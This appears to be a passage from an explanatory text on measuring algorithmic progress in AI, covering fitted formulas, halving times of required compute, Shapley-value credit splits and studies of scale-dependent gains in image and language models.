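Computing power and the number of training images are expressed as multiples of AlexNet's, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. Its predicted accuracy is σ(0.889) × σ(1.783) = 0.71 × 0.86 = 0.61, close to its actual accuracy of about 0.63.

The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, like the one in the Elo formula. Because the accuracy formula multiplies σ(C) by σ(D), a shortage of either computing power or data limits accuracy. As computing power grows, σ(C) approaches 1, but accuracy cannot exceed σ(D), which is 86% for 2012 methods and AlexNet's training images.

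The year in the formula represents algorithms. A network from a later year does better with the same computing power and number of images, and the difference is attributed to better methods. One year adds 0.159 to C, as much as multiplying computing power by 2.8 (0.154 × ln(2.8) = 0.159). By this calculation, better algorithms halve the computing power needed to reach the same C about every eight months.

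Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on random resamplings of their data and got an average of nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. A year of better algorithms could therefore be worth from 1.4 to 10 times as much computing power. The interval includes Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, so the two results do not conflict.

### Why the target can change the rate tenfold

The rate also depends on the accuracy that researchers choose as a target. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how quickly the required computing power halves for five targets:

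| Target accuracy | Halving time in months |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.7 |

The rate jumps near the highest accuracy that older methods could reach. With AlexNet's training images, the formula gives a ceiling of 85.6% for 2012 methods and 85.8% for 2013 methods. To reach 60%, a 2013 network needs about a third as much computing power as a 2012 network. To reach 85%, the 2012 network would need roughly 270 billion times AlexNet's computing power and the 2013 network 12 billion times, a 23-fold saving from a ceiling only 0.2 percentage points higher. This saving is theoretical, because nobody could have run either network.

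In this formula, the whole effect comes from the 0.019 that each year adds to D. If that number were zero, the ceiling would not move and every target would give the same halving time. The number's 95% interval runs from −0.036 to 0.089, so the data cannot show whether the ceiling rises. The chess programs and solvers showed that halving time can depend on the target, but the factor of ten is very uncertain.

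The choice of target accuracy matters much less when the target is well below the ceiling. Hernandez and Brown found a halving time of 17 months when they used the accuracy of ResNet-50, a network from 2015, instead of AlexNet's. The target is also not the main reason their estimated halving time is longer than Erdil and Besiroglu's, since the formula still gives 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, close to AlexNet's level.

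### Sharing the credit with Shapley values

Because the formula is not a simple sum, the credit for an improvement depends on which change comes first. Suppose a network from 2017 uses 100 times AlexNet's computing power and the same training images. The formula predicts these accuracies:

| | AlexNet's computing power | 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 algorithms | 60.7% | 71.2% |
| 2017 algorithms | 60.7% + 12.5 = 73.2% | 79.5% |

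The total gain is 18.8 percentage points, and there are two ways to get there:

- With computing power first, it adds 10.5 points and algorithms then add 8.3.
- With algorithms first, they add 12.5 points and computing power then adds 6.3.

Computing power gets 56% of the credit when it is counted first and 34% when it is counted second, because whichever change comes second has fewer errors left to remove. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, is a factor's average contribution over every possible order. Here it is 8.4 points (45%) for computing power and 10.4 points (55%) for algorithms. With data as a third factor, there are six orders to average.

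The shares for SAT solvers came from the same kind of averaging, but each change helped more when it was made after the other. Neither average shows what would have happened if one of the factors had stopped improving.

Erdil and Besiroglu calculated Shapley values for pairs of well-known networks:

| From | To | Algorithms | Computing power | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | – |
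| AlexNet | ViT-H/14 | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-H/14 | 35% | 43% | 21% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

AlexNet and ResNet-50 used the same number of training images, so data accounts for none of the progress in the first row. ViT-H/14 is a large vision transformer, a type of network that performed poorly at small scale in Karpathy's re-creation of LeCun's digit reader.

Algorithms contributed most to progress in image recognition in the early years, while computing power and data mattered more later. But in chess, software's share tended to be larger in studies that covered recent decades. One likely reason for the difference is that AI companies, unlike the chess testers, kept buying more chips.

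### From images to text

A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues adapted the method from image recognition to 231 such models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a known relationship:

loss = E + A / (number of parameters)^α + B / (amount of training text)^β

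E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as enlarging both by a fixed percentage every year. They found that the computing power required for a given loss halved about every eight months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months.

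Over the whole period, algorithms improved by a factor of about 22,000, or 14 doublings, while computing power grew about ten-million-fold, or 23 doublings. Algorithms therefore supplied about 38% of the combined doublings, which agrees with Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' conclusion that computing power contributed more.

### Looking for the factor of 22,000

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions behind this factor. They took a small modern transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, and replaced its newer components with older ones. Most of the newer components each saved less than half of the computing power. Together, all the changes, including the switch from an older type of network, made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for improvements they had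 not tested brought the total to about 76, which is still 290 times smaller than the factor they were trying to explain.

The researchers then tested whether the gains grow with scale by comparing a transformer with an older network, an LSTM. An LSTM reads a text one piece at a time and carries a summary forward, while a transformer relates all the pieces to one another directly. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

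A small difference in how quickly two methods improve with added computing power can produce such a growing gap. Suppose the avoidable part of a transformer's loss halves whenever its computing power grows 100-fold, while an LSTM needs a 200-fold increase. If they start equal, the LSTM needs twice as much computing power as the transformer after one halving, 32 times as much after five and 1,024 times as much after ten.

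Gundlach and colleagues extended the measured trends to the scale of large training runs in 2023:

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 |
| Other changes | 2.6 |
| Together | About 3,360 |

The first two gains depend on scale and account for 88% of the total when counted in doublings. The second came from replacing a 2020 rule that had led developers to make large models too big for the amount of text they trained on. Researchers at DeepMind published a better rule in 2022. The old rule worked well at the scale of the original experiments, so it wasted a lot of computing power only as training runs grew.

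This leaves a factor of about 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000. Better training text may explain some of it, and the original estimate may be too high. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that the estimate could have been inflated about tenfold because bigger training runs and better algorithms arrived together.

The measured growth of the gap is stronger evidence than the figure of 352, which relies on a long extrapolation. The largest network in the scaling tests had 29 million parameters, while the result for 2023 applies to runs of about 10^22 operations, roughly a million times larger than the smallest runs behind the trend. Researchers have also spent far more effort finding good settings for large transformers than for large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better.

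Scale also makes the measured rate of progress depend on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers with a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by 63% a year, but they are always about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the yearly gain by that measure is zero. The algorithm stays the same throughout, and all the apparent progress comes from larger training runs.

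### Do the gains belong to algorithms or to scale?

This is scale-adapted software, which Christiano had looked for in chess. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding and illustrates it with two simple models. In these, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used in training:

usual model: capability = A × T

extreme scale dependence: capability = min(A, T) × T

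If A and T are both 10, the second model gives a capability of 100. Raising only A to 100 changes nothing, because there is too little computing power to use the better algorithms. Raising only T to 100 gives 1,000, and raising both gives 10,000. If gains are counted in doublings and averaged over the two orders in which A and T can be raised, computing power gets three quarters of the credit, although the last tenfold gain would be impossible without better algorithms.

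The same paper offers another explanation for the historical pattern. Developers may have invented methods suited to large training runs because they expected computing power to keep growing. If it had been fixed, they might have worked on different improvements, so past gains at small scale could understate what research can achieve there.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the effect of the training text from that of the rest of the method. They collected a published model design and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations. This is a crossover experiment with datasets in place of computers. At 10^19 operations, newer text gave the same gain as a 12-fold increase in computing power, and newer designs the same gain as a 3.7-fold increase. The two gains were mostly independent,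 so they multiply to about 44-fold over six years.

Halving the requirement every eight months would have reduced it about 500-fold over the same time. The lower figure fits the finding that small training runs benefit less. It may also be lower because the comparison begins after the switch to transformers, uses only public methods and scores models on question-answering tests instead of loss.

Patel and Han's result also shows that the division of progress depends heavily on what counts as "data". Erdil and Besiroglu counted only the number of images, so better selection of images would appear in their results as algorithmic progress. Most of Patel and Han's gain from data came with better ways of collecting and filtering text, which one could equally call software.

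They warn against concluding that model design mattered little. Much of the design work kept large training runs from failing or running out of memory, so its main benefit was making more computing power usable. Careful filtering of training data may help small models most, because large ones have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text.

Scale dependence matters for forecasts of what would happen if AI systems took over AI research while the supply of chips stayed fixed. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that past gains overstate what algorithms could add in that case, but he expects the error to be small. He gives an example with invented numbers:

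1. A company trains its 2025 model with 10^25 operations and its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25.
2. Its 2025 algorithms would need 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, so the new algorithms seem 3.3 times as efficient.
3. With only 10^25 operations, the new algorithms match what the old ones achieve with 2.5 × 10^25, so the gain at the old scale is 2.5-fold.

The error is modest because training runs grew only threefold between the two measurements. It can be far larger in a comparison across a decade, such as the one between LSTMs and modern transformers. Davidson is guessing how companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the figures needed to check.

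### Sixfold a year, give or take a lot

Loss says little about how well a finished model writes code or solves problems, and most tests of such skills become too easy within a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into one scale and placed 179 models on it. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(computing power used in training) + b

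where k is the benefit of more computing power and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that the company Meta had trained in the same way. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is worth as much as multiplying computing power by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

The plausible range runs from no improvement to 50-fold, mainly because k is uncertain. One family of Meta's models gives a fourfold gain per year and another gives twentyfold. A lower k makes the same improvement in algorithms equivalent to more computing power, as does a lower assumed value of a doubling in chess. Ho, Denain and colleagues also assumed that gains do not depend on scale, because they had too little data to test this.

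In these results, the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. Better algorithms alone would have added about 0.3 units a year, or a little over half of the gain. The estimate for algorithms ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units, so their share could be anywhere from about a fifth to nine tenths.

Other estimates are higher because they measure something different. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computing power needed to reach an existing level of capability falls 16- to 60-fold a year. A commenter on the post objected that the result depends mainly on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose makers used enormous computing power to compensate for inefficient methods. If the first model to reach some level wastes most of its computing power, a later one can look 20 times as efficient even if the best algorithms have improved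 only threefold.

### Better algorithms, found with more computing power

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the company's 2026 models, including some of the most capable of their time, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders have generally overestimated how much computing power its models need, as the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If these overestimates have grown over the years, studies that rely on them attribute too much of the progress to computing power.

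Recent progress is also harder to divide because training now has two main stages. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and reinforcement learning then adjusts its weights according to how well it does on practice tasks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss after pretraining but scored 127 and 149 on a capability scale. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which is a better method but also uses additional computing power.

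Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the logarithm of perplexity, a measure of pretraining loss, has fallen about seven times faster at OpenAI since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The change in loss alone does not show whether algorithms, text or larger training runs caused the acceleration.

Kaplan gives algorithms most of the credit but also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because developers use computing power to find out which algorithms work, while studies of efficiency usually count only the final training run. Suppose a company runs 2,000 experiments, each with 1% of the computing power of its final run. Together, the experiments use 20 times as much as the final run, but if they lead to a better method, an efficiency study counts the whole improvement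 as algorithmic.

Moravec made a similar argument in 1976, and Stockfish's developers rely on large numbers of test games in the same way. Scale dependence strengthens the link between computing power and algorithmic progress, since small experiments can miss the value of an idea. In the model Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use for their forecast in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, spending on computing power also speeds up algorithmic progress. Slower growth in computing power therefore holds back capabilities by slowing the growth of both final training runs and the supply of better algorithms.
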